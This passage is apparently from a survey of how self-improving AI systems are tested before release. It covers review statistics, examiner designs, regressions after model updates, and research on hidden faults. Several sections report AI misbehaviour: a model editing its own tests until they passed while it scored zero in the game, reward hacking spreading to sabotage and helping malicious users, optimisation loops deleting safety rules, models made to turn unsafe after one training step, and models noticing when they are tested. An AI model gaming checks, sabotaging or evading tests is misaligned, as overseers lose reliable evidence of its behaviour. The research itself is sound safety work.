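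Pull requests per active developer rose from an average of 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. By then, the company attributed about 90% of them to AI. Total pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, partly because more people were contributing, while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
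| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

These percentages understate the change because the total also grew. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were later 310, and the number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99. The number that people commented on rose from about 39 to 65, but most of the additional human reviews were approvals without comment. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled.

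The decline also affected code written by people. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those attributed to AI were no less likely to get a human review. They received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merging, after allowing for their size. Reviewers seem to have taken at least as much care over AI code when they looked at it closely, but they looked closely at a smaller share of all code.

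*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open AI projects from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use. The rate for pull requests with such signs was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor. This suggests that a few very active contributors account for much of it. Among those the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, to below 30%.

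*On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most open-source pull requests written by a person together with an AI tool closed without any explicit review. Those from people who didn't own the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, although reviewers usually check outsiders more carefully. People who do review AI-generated code may have to work harder. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

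### Why flat revert rates don't settle the matter

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the thinner review had no visible effect on quality. The share of pull requests that were merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. These figures are not enough to conclude that much of the earlier human review was unnecessary.

The merge rate can't support that conclusion, because it depends on the reviewers' own decisions. If they become more lenient, they approve more faulty changes and the rate stays high.

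Reverts come later and are better evidence, but people revert only the faulty changes they notice. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company merges 1,000 changes, 40 of them faulty, and notices and reverts half of the faulty ones, for a revert rate of 2%. A year later it merges 3,100 changes. The share of faulty ones has doubled to 8%, or 248 changes, but people now read less of the code and notice only a quarter of the faults. They revert 62 changes, so the revert rate is still 2%, even though the number of unnoticed faults has risen from 20 to 186.

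Developers can also repair a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one, which is especially tempting when an AI tool can write the repair in minutes. Such repairs would count as bug fixes, which He and colleagues estimate grew 2.6 times per developer with AI use, while all pull requests grew 1.8 times. The company's records don't show whether the additional fixes repaired old faults or new ones in AI-written code. It is mildly reassuring that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the same project during the next one or two weeks. But that test doesn't track which files changed, and it would miss faults that take months to appear.

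He and colleagues interpret their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they can't rule out slower harms. A more direct test would be to plant known faults among the changes awaiting review and count how many the reviewers catch. Qin and colleagues tested an automatic gate this way, using damaged robot controllers. Counting planted faults wouldn't depend on anyone noticing a fault in service, so it could show review getting weaker before users were affected.

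## Experiments: complete systems with a separate examiner

### Learning in the field without an examiner

*Self-Updating Models with Error Remediation* (Doak, Smith and Ingram, 2020), from Sandia National Laboratories, describes a system that learns while it serves and has no release gate. The system, SUMER, is designed to keep classifiers up to date where people can't easily send them new labels, for example because the connection is slow or the data are sensitive. It labels incoming data with the model's own predictions, tries to correct the wrong labels, retrains the model and goes on serving.

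In a simple test on satellite images that might contain a ship, self-labelling improved performance by about 10% when people had labelled only 5% to 10% of the images. In another simple test, on an artificial problem with two classes, the researchers flipped a fifth of the labels at random, and the correction step added about 5 points of accuracy. However, a different choice of starting labels on the same kind of problem lowered accuracy by about 15 points.

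The correction step has a weakness that Doak and colleagues call model coupling. Many correction methods estimate how often one class is mistaken for another and assume that the mistakes within a class are random. Labels flipped at random fit that assumption, but the model's own mistakes depend on what is in the picture. A corrector built from the same data tends to make the same mistakes, so it leaves the wrong labels unchanged. Doak and colleagues suspect that this is why, in one test, SUMER did only slightly better than a model that had its starting labels corrected once and was never updated.

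That test also left out 2,000 harder images, such as partial ships, because the project did not address changes in the incoming data. The conclusion that frequent updating has "minimal downside risk" therefore applies only when the incoming data stays the same. If the data did change, SUMER would have no independent test to reveal that an update had made things worse.

### What the learner may know about the test

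Letting the learner write its own tests does not solve this. Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, had language models write programs that play Atari games. In each of ten rounds, the model could edit both the program and the tests it used to judge the program. GPT-5.5's program for Seaquest ended with a perfect score on the model's own tests but zero points in the game, where random play earns 68.

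The researchers then added a hidden test that compares each new program with the current one. The model can't see the test or its scores, only whether the new program was accepted. If the new program is clearly worse, the system restores the previous program and its tests.

On the game Breakout, six models averaged 9.1 points without a gate and 21.5 with the hidden test. A gate based on the model's own tests did no better than no gate. When the hidden test also revealed its scores, the average fell to 15.4, and no model did better than it had when the scores were hidden. Each model had only three runs and the results varied widely, so the size of the difference is uncertain. But the drop fits the theory that a learner can use detailed scores to fit a test without improving at the task.

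### One round of the Lua system

In Schröder's Lua system, the learner gets even less from the examiner, which sends it nothing during a run. In each round, the current model writes programs and the interpreter runs them to get their true output. Any program whose output the model mispredicts at least once in four tries joins the training pool.

This favors harder programs without excluding all the easier ones. A program the model predicts correctly 90% of the time still has a 34% chance of entering the pool. Programs the model never predicts correctly also enter, and the model can learn from them because the interpreter supplies the answer.

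Each round trains a new adapter from the base model, so mistakes in one adapter's weights can't pass directly to the next, although each adapter influences which programs enter the pool. An earlier version of the system kept training the same adapter, and two of its four runs stopped improving in the third round. The four runs of the new version lasted three rounds each and differed only in their random seeds.

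### How the examiner works

The examiner is a separate program that holds the exam. For each candidate, the learner writes a folder containing the adapter's identity and a list of every program used to train or check it during practice. The examiner loads its own copies of the base model and the adapter and checks their digital fingerprints, so the learner can't submit one model and have another graded.

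The examiner then removes exam questions that match a listed program, ignoring comments and spacing. It asks each remaining question once and compares the candidate with its predecessor using a paired sign test. It releases only totals, signed with a key the learner doesn't have. When the examiner compared the base model with itself, both copies got the same 12 of 889 questions right, so later differences came from the models, not the grading.

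Removing overlaps matters even if the learner never sees the exam. In each of three runs in an earlier series, the model proposed one or two programs identical to ones in the exam. In a separate exploratory experiment, the prompt listed the test questions as examples not to repeat, but the model copied them, and most of that round's training tasks were test questions. The examiner's filter removes only near-exact copies, so a program with the same structure but different values stays in the exam.

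The separation also doesn't keep information about the exam from the people running the experiment. The work is a preprint from Schröder's company, Swedish Embedded AB, and the same operators ran the learner and the examiner. They saw total scores on the 889-question exam before designing each new version of the learner, so those scores could have influenced the design. They therefore drew a fresh exam of 2,340 questions after the runs.

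Outsiders can repeat the original exam with a published version of the examiner, which reproduced all 12 of the original pass decisions. The company hasn't released the fresh exam's questions or the program that generated them, so outsiders can't repeat that exam.

### Results on the fresh exam

On the original exam, the number of correct answers rose from 12 for the base model to between 192 and 241 after three rounds. Every round in every run passed the sign test, which met Schröder's preregistered criterion. But he had selected questions that the base model failed, so almost any change to the model would have produced a gain in the first round. The questions on the fresh exam were not selected this way.

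| Model, answering without written reasoning | Training programs | Correct on the fresh exam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 8.3% |
| After round 1 | 300 | 8.7% |
| After round 2 | 900 | 13.8% |
| After round 3 | 2,100 | 16.7% |
| Round 3 data, different random seed | 2,100 | 16.9% |
| One fit on programs from the base model | 900 | 12.4% |
| One fit on programs from the base model | 2,100 | 14.6% |

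The registered criteria were not met on this exam because the first round brought no measurable gain. The second and third rounds added 5.0 and 2.9 points, both more than chance would easily explain.

The last row shows a test of whether training in rounds helped. Schröder had the base model write and select all 2,100 programs, then trained on them once. This achieved about three quarters of the gain from three rounds. The difference of 2.1 points has a margin of error from −0.2 to 4.6, and the three rounds took 57% more training steps. The experiment therefore supports training on more verified answers, but doesn't establish that an improved model produces better practice material.

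The exam also measures a narrow skill. The untrained base model gets at least 47.3% right when it can reason in writing before it answers, so a user who wanted correct predictions would do better to turn reasoning on than to use any of the trained adapters.

### Answers lost between versions

The third-round adapters failed on 14% to 30% of the original exam questions that their predecessors had answered, even though each had trained on all of its predecessor's programs and 1,200 more. The total number of correct answers still rose in every run, because each adapter also answered 67 to 99 questions that its predecessor had missed.

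Much of this exchange comes from randomness in training. When Schröder retrained the third-round adapters on the same data with a different seed, average accuracy hardly changed, but the retrained adapters failed about 14% of the fresh-exam questions that the originals had answered correctly. The two exams differ, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that this randomness accounts for more than half of the losses.

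In the first round, even more answers switched between right and wrong. On the fresh exam, the new adapters missed an average of about 72 of the 194 questions the base model had answered correctly, and correctly answered about 82 that it had missed. The overall score improved slightly, but a user would have seen more than a third of the previously correct answers go wrong.

Noise alone can also produce a significant result. One of the retrained adapters beat its original by 87 questions to 57, enough to pass the sign test. That may be a good reason to release that adapter, but it isn't evidence that the system has learned anything new, since the training data were identical.

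The loss affects users the same way whether noise or forgetting caused it. The release gate that Schröder specifies for the full system limits how far overall accuracy on earlier tests can fall, but many individual answers can change within that limit. Those tests also come from material that earlier versions never trained on, so a version could forget the facts its predecessor had learned and still pass. Schröder acknowledges that the system does not yet test what each version had learned.

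### An inner gate that rejected nothing

The examiner measured the results, but a simpler inner gate determined which model would write the next round's programs. The gate used 400 development programs and accepted any candidate with more wins than losses. It accepted all twelve. It had also accepted all twelve candidates in the previous series, including one that then answered ten fewer exam questions than its predecessor.

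Requiring a statistically significant gain would not have solved the problem, because it would have rejected three of the twelve candidates in the main experiment even though all twelve passed the original exam. One of the three had only 25 wins to 19 losses on the development programs but 99 to 55 on the exam. A stricter gate would therefore also need more test programs. The learner had an optional gate of the kind Gao and colleagues propose, but no run used it.

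An inner gate did prevent one failure in the exploratory experiment. Some practice programs printed random numbers from a fixed seed, so their output was repeatable but not defined by the Lua language. The external check supplied these programs' real output, but training on it still did harm. The candidate went from 0 to 4 correct out of 4 on the skill it had practised, while its correct answers on the other skills fell from 35 to 20. The gate rejected the candidate because the gate also tested skills outside that round's practice.

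### No gain on larger tasks

Schröder also tried the approach on software repositories. A model with 8 billion weights trained on successful repairs by a 27-billion model, so it learned from a stronger teacher and not only from itself. It solved an average of 23.0 of 46 unseen tasks, compared with 20.0 before training. It did better on 18 groups of tasks and worse on 12, which is too small a difference to establish a gain. The same adapter had shown a significant gain on the development tasks Schröder used to choose it.

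In another experiment, the 27-billion-parameter model trained on its own attempts to repair software and firmware and to design mechanical parts. The gate promoted two candidates in succession, but the base model's original score came from an older version of the serving software, which had cut off some of its attempts. When the base model was retested on the newer software, the first promoted version no longer beat it, and the second showed no measurable gain either.

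Server load had also distorted the scores. About a hundred agents shared one graphics card, and some correct attempts ran out of time. Because of these failures, the Lua examiner runs every model itself on the same software. The base model also already solved about nine in ten of the agent tasks, so the test could have shown only a small improvement.

### SIFT and its frozen test

*A Classifier That Teaches Itself* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) describes SIFT, a document classifier from the software company FlowX.AI. A cheap model labels each page and gives it a confidence score. Pages with low scores go to a language model that acts as a judge. If the judge's confidence is high enough, its label also enters the training data. A review queue shows people the least certain labels first.

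The system can start retraining automatically, for example after collecting 200 new labels. It then runs two checks on the candidate model. The candidate's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, must not fall on any class the customer has marked as protected, such as non-disclosure agreements. The candidate must also do no worse on a frozen test set that never enters the training data. Automatically trained candidates wait in a second queue. They can go live without approval if they pass both checks and meet any required gain in accuracy. Otherwise, a person decides.

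The rule protecting important classes rejects a candidate if its score on any of them falls, even by chance. Suppose a candidate is exactly as good as the incumbent and its scores on three protected classes vary independently, with no ties. Each score has about a 50% chance of falling, so the candidate passes all three only about one time in eight. But with a single protected class, a slightly worse candidate has nearly an even chance of passing.

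The gate checks new versions of the cheap model but not the judge's answers, which reach users immediately. The customer's configuration file contains both the judge's instructions and the frozen test. If its author misunderstands a type of document, the judge may label such documents wrongly and the test may count the same mistake as correct. Răduță and colleagues acknowledge that a blind spot shared by the judge and the test would persist.

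### What FlowX.AI measured

FlowX.AI has published no measurements of SIFT in production. The paper's example of a legal team whose system never released a version that did worse on its protected class is an illustration with invented figures. The actual experiment used a simpler classifier on news articles, with "Business" as the protected class.

The starting classifier was deliberately weak and got 66.1% of 1,000 test articles right. It sent about 40% of them to the judge. Răduță and colleagues tried two language models as the judge, and each mislabeled about one in six of the articles it received. Even so, training on the judge's labels from a separate set of articles raised the classifier's own accuracy to 71.8%, whichever judge supplied them. The score for Business rose from 0.609 to about 0.69, and the gate accepted both candidates.

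For a third candidate, the researchers gave 60% of the Business articles a wrong label. Its score fell to 0.345, and the gate rejected it. So the gate can stop a large and obvious failure, but three candidates provide little evidence of how it handles small ones. The experiment did not test the review queue or changes in the incoming documents over time.

In a later experiment, a small open model was trained to replace the commercial judge. With this judge, the system scored 92.5% on the same test articles, compared with 92.3% for Claude Opus 5 alone, a difference of two articles. The small model learned from the same labelled articles as the cheap classifier. If a customer trained both models on labels from an earlier judge, both could inherit that judge's errors, making the new judge a less independent check.

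*TRACER* (Rida, 2026) tested a similar design, in which a classifier that takes little compute to run learns from a deployed language model's answers. The gate that controls release blocked the classifier in all nine trials on a task that required comparing the meaning of two sentences. On a task with 150 kinds of user request, the gate passed a classifier that agreed with the language model on 95.2% of the gate's examples, just above the 95% target, but on only 93.0% of a separate test.

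The gate also measured agreement with the language model, not correctness. The language model had invented seven categories that didn't belong to the task. The classifier learned to reproduce them, and the gate counted each match as a success.

### The three designs compared

None of these papers reports results from real users. Doak and colleagues simulated a stream of new data, Schröder ran the Lua models without a public service, and Răduță and colleagues tested a substitute classifier.

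| | SUMER | Lua system | SIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of labels | The model's own predictions, after automatic correction | The Lua interpreter | A language model, with some human review |
| Who holds the test | Nobody, because the design has no release test | A separate program, run by the same operators as the learner | The customer, in the same file as the judge's instructions |
| What returns to the learner | Its own corrected labels | Nothing during a run, though its designers see the totals afterwards | Labels that people correct after seeing which scores fell |
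| What triggers release | New data and a completed update | In the experiment, any net gain on the inner gate starts the next round, and no version goes to users | No fall on the protected classes or the frozen test, or a person's approval |

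## Experiments: faults that pass the test before release

A candidate can pass a careful, correctly marked test and still have a fault that later reaches users, as happened in 2025 with an update to GPT-4o. Some faults are new errors hidden by a higher average score. Others do no harm until something changes after the test, such as the instructions given to the model, the model that runs a harness, or the weights.

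### Answers that used to be right

*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls a test case a negative flip if the old version got it right and the new one gets it wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. Each flip rate is a share of all test cases, and the change in accuracy is the positive flip rate minus the negative flip rate. An update that breaks 10% of cases and repairs 11% therefore raises accuracy by one percentage point.

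In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) measured how answers change when developers replace an application's base model. They trained an adapter for the same task on the old and new versions of several open models, then compared the answers. The last column of the table divides the number of flips (answers that went from right to wrong) by the number of answers the old version got right, which is closer to what an existing user would notice.

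| Update | Task | Accuracy, old to new | Negative flip rate | Old correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to 2 | Choosing how a text continues | 72.7% to 72.9% | 10.3% | 14% |
| Llama 1 to 2 | School mathematics | 24.5% to 33.1% | 8.5% | 35% |
| Vicuna 1.3 to 1.5 | School mathematics | 26.7% to 29.9% | 11.6% | 43% |
| Phi 1.5 to 2 | School mathematics | 30.0% to 48.2% | 5.9% | 20% |
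| Phi 1 to 1.5 | Choosing how a text continues | 32.4% to 69.8% | 2.5% | 8% |

Most of these updates would pass a paired significance test. On the 1,319 problems of the mathematics test, the Llama update has about 226 wins and 112 losses, so it passes easily, even though the updated model fails a third of the problems that the old one solved.

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) found the same thing in later open models. One problem was to calculate the weekly income of a teacher with five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, each with 15 students paying $15. Qwen2.5 correctly answered $7,425. Qwen3, with its reasoning mode off, answered $2,925, which would be right if the week had only one weekday. On a set of short programming exercises, the old versions solved 43 to 125, depending on the update, and the new versions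 failed 10 to 17 of those.

Sheng and Lu also tried to predict which answers would flip. The old model's low confidence in an answer only partly explains the flips, and the best predictor differs between multiple-choice questions, mathematics and code. As a proof of concept, they sent the riskiest cases back to the old model, which requires keeping both models running.

Echterhoff and colleagues tried to prevent the flips in training by adding an adapter that learns to imitate the new model where the adapter's own prediction is right and the old model where it is wrong. For the Llama update in the first row, this cut the negative flip rate from 10.3% to 6.1% and raised accuracy to 79.5%. The higher accuracy explains some of the drop, since a model with fewer errors has fewer chances to flip, but not all of it, because flips fell by about 40% and errors by only 24%. The method did little when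 the new model was far better than the old one, and in one such case, the Phi 1 to 1.5 update on mathematics, it lowered accuracy by three points.

Upgrading a language model that acts as the judge in a release gate or data filter causes the same problem, because the standard changes with the model. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) gave successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama the same instructions for grading how relevant passages were to search queries, then compared the grades with human ones.

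With one set of instructions, upgrading the judge from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini lowered exact agreement with the human grades from 55.8% to 35.6%. With another, which breaks the judgement into a list of questions, the same upgrade raised agreement from 39.0% to 45.1%. Even when a newer judge was better on average, it got some grades wrong that the older one had got right. Yu and colleagues report a regression rate of 5.7% for one Gemini upgrade that improved agreement, and 6.7% for the upgrade from Llama 3 to 3.1. A developer who upgrades the judge therefore has to score the incumbent again with the new judge before comparing a candidate with it.

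### Safeguards that cover for one another

A harness often has several safeguards against the same harm, so that one still holds if another fails. As long as one is enough to prevent the harm, measuring harm can't reveal whether the others are still there. Liu and Long (2026), in *Masked Erosion*, call the deletion of such a spare safeguard "masked". They ran 411 self-improvement loops under ten gate rules to see how many of these deletions get through. In all but 18 loops, every proposed change deleted one randomly chosen safeguard. The experiments therefore measure how gates handle such deletions, but provide little evidence of how often real optimisers propose them.

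In one of their two environments, an assistant works with simulated shopping, email and payment apps, and its notes sometimes contain another user's working login. Four written safeguards deal with this:

- Each note names the owner of the login.
- The assistant uses a login from the notes only if it matches the user's own record.
- After logging in, it checks whose account it has opened.
- It never acts on another person's account.

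The researchers measured misuse for all 16 combinations of these rules on tasks that contained such a login. With no safeguards, the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash misused the login in 69% of runs. With only the owner's name, it never did, and with only the matching rule, it did so in 0.8% of runs. Masked deletions, which left enough protection in place, caused new harm in 1.6% of runs, compared with 42.2% for other deletions. A typical test batch of 40 tasks contained about four with such a login, so a gate that audited them all would notice a masked deletion only about 6% of the time.

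The decision then depends on task success, which the safeguards reduced only slightly for the DeepSeek model in this environment. Over 27 loops, the greedy gate accepted 48% of the proposed deletions, while a paired significance test accepted 4%. The greedy gate also accepted 36% of edits that changed nothing, so luck explains most of its acceptances. Five of the six loops that used the greedy gate ended without adequate protection, compared with none of the six that used the paired test.

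The paired test stops helping when a safeguard actually lowers the agent's score. In the other environment, an agent clears stale entries from a simulated computer service, and with only three steps per ticket, the safety checks use up steps it needs. The DeepSeek model solved 30% of ordinary tickets with all four safeguards and 100% with none. Deleting a safeguard therefore raises the score, and the significance test is right, by its own standard, to accept the deletion. The most important rule was to ask the owner before deleting anything. Across three models, the paired gate accepted the deletion of that rule in 15 of the 20 cases where it was the first safeguard removed.

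Larger test batches made this worse. When asking the owner lowered task success by 15 points, all six harnesses stayed protected with batches of 20 tasks and lost their protection with batches of 40. To pass at the 5% level, a change needs at least five wins with no losses. A 15-point gain produces about three wins in 20 tasks and six in 40. More test data improves statistical guarantees, but here it also lets the gate detect and accept smaller gains from removing a safeguard. With batches of 120 tasks, the gate also accepted removing safeguards that lowered task success by only 3 or 8 points. That evidence is weaker because those batches repeated only 60 distinct tasks, and counting each task once would reverse 4 of the 10 acceptances.

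### What a harm audit leaves behind

One of the stricter gates checked every trap task in its batch and rejected any candidate that caused new harm. In one loop, it still accepted three deletions in a row, which left only one of the original four safeguards, the matching rule. The resulting harness looked safe, with misuse in 2.5% of runs, but misuse rose to 57.5% when So and colleagues ran it with a weaker model, Qwen3-30B. The original harness had no misuse under either model.

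For the DeepSeek model, the owner's name and the matching rule were interchangeable, but the weaker model, Qwen3-30B, relied mainly on the owner's name. With Qwen3-30B, harnesses that kept the name and at least one other safeguard led to misuse in 2 of 200 runs, while those without the name led to misuse in 89 of 200.

The table compares gates over six loops each in the app environment. The margin is the smallest number of deletions that would make a harness unsafe with the DeepSeek model. The original harness had a margin of 2.

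| Gate | Loops that ended unprotected | Average final margin | Misuse with the weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5 of 6 | 0.33 | 48% |
| Greedy, with an audit of about four trap tasks per batch | 1 of 6 | 0.83 | 40% |
| Greedy, with 120 audit runs per version | none | 1.17 | 21% |
| Greedy, testing the harness with each safeguard removed in turn | none | 1.33 | 4% |
| Paired significance test | none | 1.83 | 0.4% |

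The 120-run audit kept every harness safe with the model it was tested on, but five of the six would become unsafe if they lost one more safeguard. The gate in the fourth row accepts an edit to the safety rules only if the new harness would stay safe after losing any one of its remaining safeguards. In the clean-up environment, where the paired test failed, this gate kept all six loops protected, but task success was 35 points lower than under the greedy gate. The gate checks whole rules, not their wording, and in all three loops where a model could rewrite the text freely, the matching rule became weaker.

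A less demanding remedy is to freeze the safety text so that the optimiser can't edit it. When So and colleagues did this in four loops with free rewriting, none lost any safety text, their task success was the highest of any group with free rewriting, and misuse with the weaker model was 1.9%. In the clean-up environment, freezing only the rule about asking the owner protected all six loops but lowered the score by 5 points.

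Freezing works only if the developer knows which text matters. GEPA, an existing program that optimises prompts, kept the login rules word for word in all three of its optimisation runs. But in two of them it rewrote the notes template into an instruction to log in with whatever was stored there. The DeepSeek model still obeyed the rules, but the weaker model misused logins in 2 of 40 runs with one of the resulting harnesses and 5 of 40 with the other, compared with none of 80 with the original.

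The mechanism looks sound, but the size of the damage depends heavily on which model later uses the harness. Qwen3-30B solves only about 5% of the ordinary app tasks, so few developers would choose it for that job, and two stronger models rarely misused logins with any harness that was still safe under DeepSeek. The researchers registered 177 predictions before running the tests, and 113 of them (64%) held. Only 7 of the 14 tests behind the main claims came out as predicted, although none of the misses reversed a claim. All seven predictions about batch size were correct.

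### Faults that the next update exposes

A model may also change after it has passed the test, for instance when a customer trains it further or when it adapts to a task in service. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that a test that examines only a model's outputs cannot guarantee how the model will behave after even one more training step, however many questions the test contains.

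The proof relies on different weights being able to give identical outputs. For example, a toy model multiplies its input by two weights, u and v. If both weights are 1, the output equals the input. The same is true if u is 0.01 and v is 100, so no one can tell the two models apart by asking them questions. But training changes each weight in proportion to the other. If one step adds 0.01 × v to u and 0.01 × u to v, the first model then multiplies its input by 1.02 and the second by 101.

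Bakman and colleagues do the same with the matrices in a network's last layer. Under mild conditions, for any forbidden answer and any training data, they can choose weights that leave the network's current outputs unchanged but produce the forbidden answer after one training step on that data. A network with more spare weights can hold more forbidden answers in this way.

The theorem establishes that such models exist, but not that ordinary training produces them. It also doesn't rule out other kinds of test. A developer can inspect the weights, or update a copy of the model and test it, though the result is evidence only about that particular update.

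To see whether real language models could behave like this, the researchers deliberately trained two small open models to act well before an update and badly after it. The update was a single training step on 32 harmless examples. These are the results for Llama-3.2-3B:

| Data used for the single step | Ordinary model: safe replies to harmful requests | Fragile model: safe replies to harmful requests | Fragile model: correct trivia answers |
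|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 97.5% | 95.4% | 54.9% |
| The 32 everyday instructions used to build the fragile model | 97.3% | 8.5% | 6.2% |
| Other examples from the same collection | 97.3% | 9.4% | 8.1% |
| A different collection of instructions | 98.7% | 22.3% | 52.6% |
| School mathematics problems | 97.5% | 92.3% | 54.9% |

Before the update, the fragile model scored about as well as the ordinary one. Afterwards it answered most harmful requests and gave false answers to trivia questions it had previously got right. Before the update, a version built for a privacy test revealed none of the facts it was supposed to have forgotten; afterwards it revealed all of them.

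The effect was weaker when the new data looked different, and mathematics problems hardly triggered it. With a training step a tenth as large, the researchers couldn't build a model that passed the tests beforehand and failed them afterwards. They leave open whether anything similar arises unintentionally.

Testing every candidate after training gives a practising system some protection. The hidden fault would surface in the next candidate before it served any users, and the tests could catch it if they covered that behaviour. The danger is greater when a system keeps learning after it passes the tests, or when a developer skips the safety tests because the update was small and its data harmless, since one version's pass doesn't show that later versions are safe.

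### Traits carried by harmless-looking data

Harmless data can also carry a trait from one model to another. In 2025 Cloud and co-authors reported that a model can pick up another model's preferences from text unrelated to those preferences, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told a "teacher" model that it loved, for example, cats, had it continue lists of random numbers, and filtered out everything except correctly formatted numbers. They then trained a "student" model on 10,000 of these lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the teacher's favourite more often than it had before training.

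Transfer normally requires the teacher and the student to share a base model. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), number lists from the open model OLMo did not pass on a preference for cats, dogs or tigers to Qwen, and lists from Qwen had no clear effect on OLMo. This requirement protects a developer who buys training data from an unrelated model, but not one who runs the usual practice loop, where the incumbent writes the data and the candidate starts from the same base. A data filter that checks every example for correctness would pass the number lists, because they contain no errors.

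Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. It depended on the adapter's size, peaking at a larger size for eagles than for cats, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. But many practice loops, including the Lua system, train adapters.

The effect also depended on the standing instruction given to the model, which matters more for a release test. One student was trained with an instruction that introduced it as ChatGPT. With that instruction, 97.9% of its answers mentioned wolves, the teacher's favourite. With the standard Qwen instruction the figure was 0.9%, and with no instruction it was 13.0%, against 8.9% for an untrained model. A release test that used the Qwen instruction would have missed the preference, while users given the ChatGPT version would have seen wolves mentioned in nearly every answer. Testing candidates with exactly the instructions they will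 have in service removes this particular gap.

*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) finds that the effect reproduces reliably, but that its strength depends on the trait, the task and the model, and that some models don't show it. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), which used favourite colours as the traits, finds that a student can take on a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own. A test for the teacher's known quirks may therefore check for the wrong trait.

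Skills can also transfer this way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student improved at counting letters, from 27.3% correct to as much as 59.8%, by training on unrelated text from a teacher that had learned the skill. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a judge can pass on a trait through its scores, without writing anything the student sees. The trait transferred in 17 of 48 experimental arrangements, and transfer stopped when the researchers removed the difference between the judges' rewards. A system that grades its own practice can therefore pick up an unwanted trait from the model that does the grading, even if the tasks come from an independent source. Grades from an interpreter or a proof checker don't depend on a model's preferences.

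### Habits that spread beyond the practice task

Practice can also teach a bad habit directly. In reward hacking, a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grader instead of doing the task. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) found that this habit can spread beyond the kind of task where the model learned it. The researchers gave a model information about such exploits and trained it on some of the company's own programming environments where the exploits worked. The model learned to use them, and it also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and attempt sabotage when working as a coding agent, although the training had not rewarded any of these other behaviors.

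Ordinary safety training then made the model behave well in conversations resembling that training, but some misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent. The model would have passed a pre-release test made up of chat questions. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) treats this as a wider problem, in which common interventions hide such misbehaviour until a particular context triggers it.

Preventing the reward hacking worked, as did safety training on a wider variety of tasks. A less obvious remedy was to tell the model during training that exploiting the grader was acceptable. The model still learned the exploits, but it largely didn't develop the wider misbehaviour. A plausible explanation is that a model learns something general about what sort of system it is when it cheats against its instructions, whereas it doesn't when it has permission. The exploits remain, so a developer still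 has to repair the grader before its scores can count towards a release.

Release tests for agents therefore need to include agent tasks as well as chat questions. Even then, models increasingly detect when they are being tested, so passing is weaker evidence of how they will behave with users.

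## Records of long-running systems: NELL and the Go programs

Most of the experiments described so far were short. The Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL), a program at Carnegie Mellon University, began reading the web in January 2010 and was still adding to its store of facts more than seven years later. It had no reliable way to check whether those facts were true. The Go programs that the AI company DeepMind trained in 2017 could reliably check their results, because the rules of Go determine who has won a finished game.

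### How NELL decided what to believe

Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues describe the first version of NELL in *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (2010). They gave it 123 categories, such as cities and birds, and 55 relations, such as which athlete plays for which team, with 10 to 15 correct examples of each. NELL had to find more examples on the web. Many facts appear there in different words, so a system that recognises a fact in one wording can learn other wordings from it and use those to find new facts.

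Four components proposed facts:

- The pattern learner collected phrases that tend to surround known examples, such as "mayor of X" for cities.
- The list reader looked for web pages whose lists or tables contained known examples, and took the other entries.
- The spelling classifier judged a name by its form. A name that ends in "college", for instance, is probably a university.
- The rule learner inferred new relations from old ones. An athlete in the NBA, for instance, probably plays basketball.

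Each proposal started as a candidate belief. NELL promoted it to a full belief if one component gave it a probability above 90%, or if several components proposed it with less confidence. Constraints between categories could block a promotion. NELL would not classify something as a city if it had already classified it as a bird, and a "plays for" relation had to link an athlete to a team.

More than half of the promoted beliefs had support from several components. The rest needed support from only one. The 90% threshold was easier to meet than it sounds, because the pattern learner set the probability at 1 − 0.5^c, where c is the number of its patterns that had found the candidate belief. Four patterns were enough, giving a probability of 93.75%. The formula treats the patterns as independent evidence, even though several may come from the same mistaken example.

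The researchers published NELL's promoted beliefs online, and its components learned from the same beliefs in the next round. Promotion therefore determined both what was published and what was used for training, so a mistaken belief that was promoted ended up in both. The first version also never withdrew a belief after promoting it.

### Semantic drift

In semantic drift, a system learns a bad pattern from one wrong fact, and the pattern brings in more wrong facts. Mitchell illustrates this in *Never Ending Language Learning* with a system that learns to identify cities from the examples Paris, Pittsburgh, Seattle and Montpelier. It picks up the pattern "live in X", which finds San Francisco and Berlin but also "denial". Once "denial" counts as a city, the system learns the pattern "traits such as X", which adds "anxiety" and "selfishness". A constraint can stop this at the first step,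 but only if the system already classifies "denial" as something other than a city.

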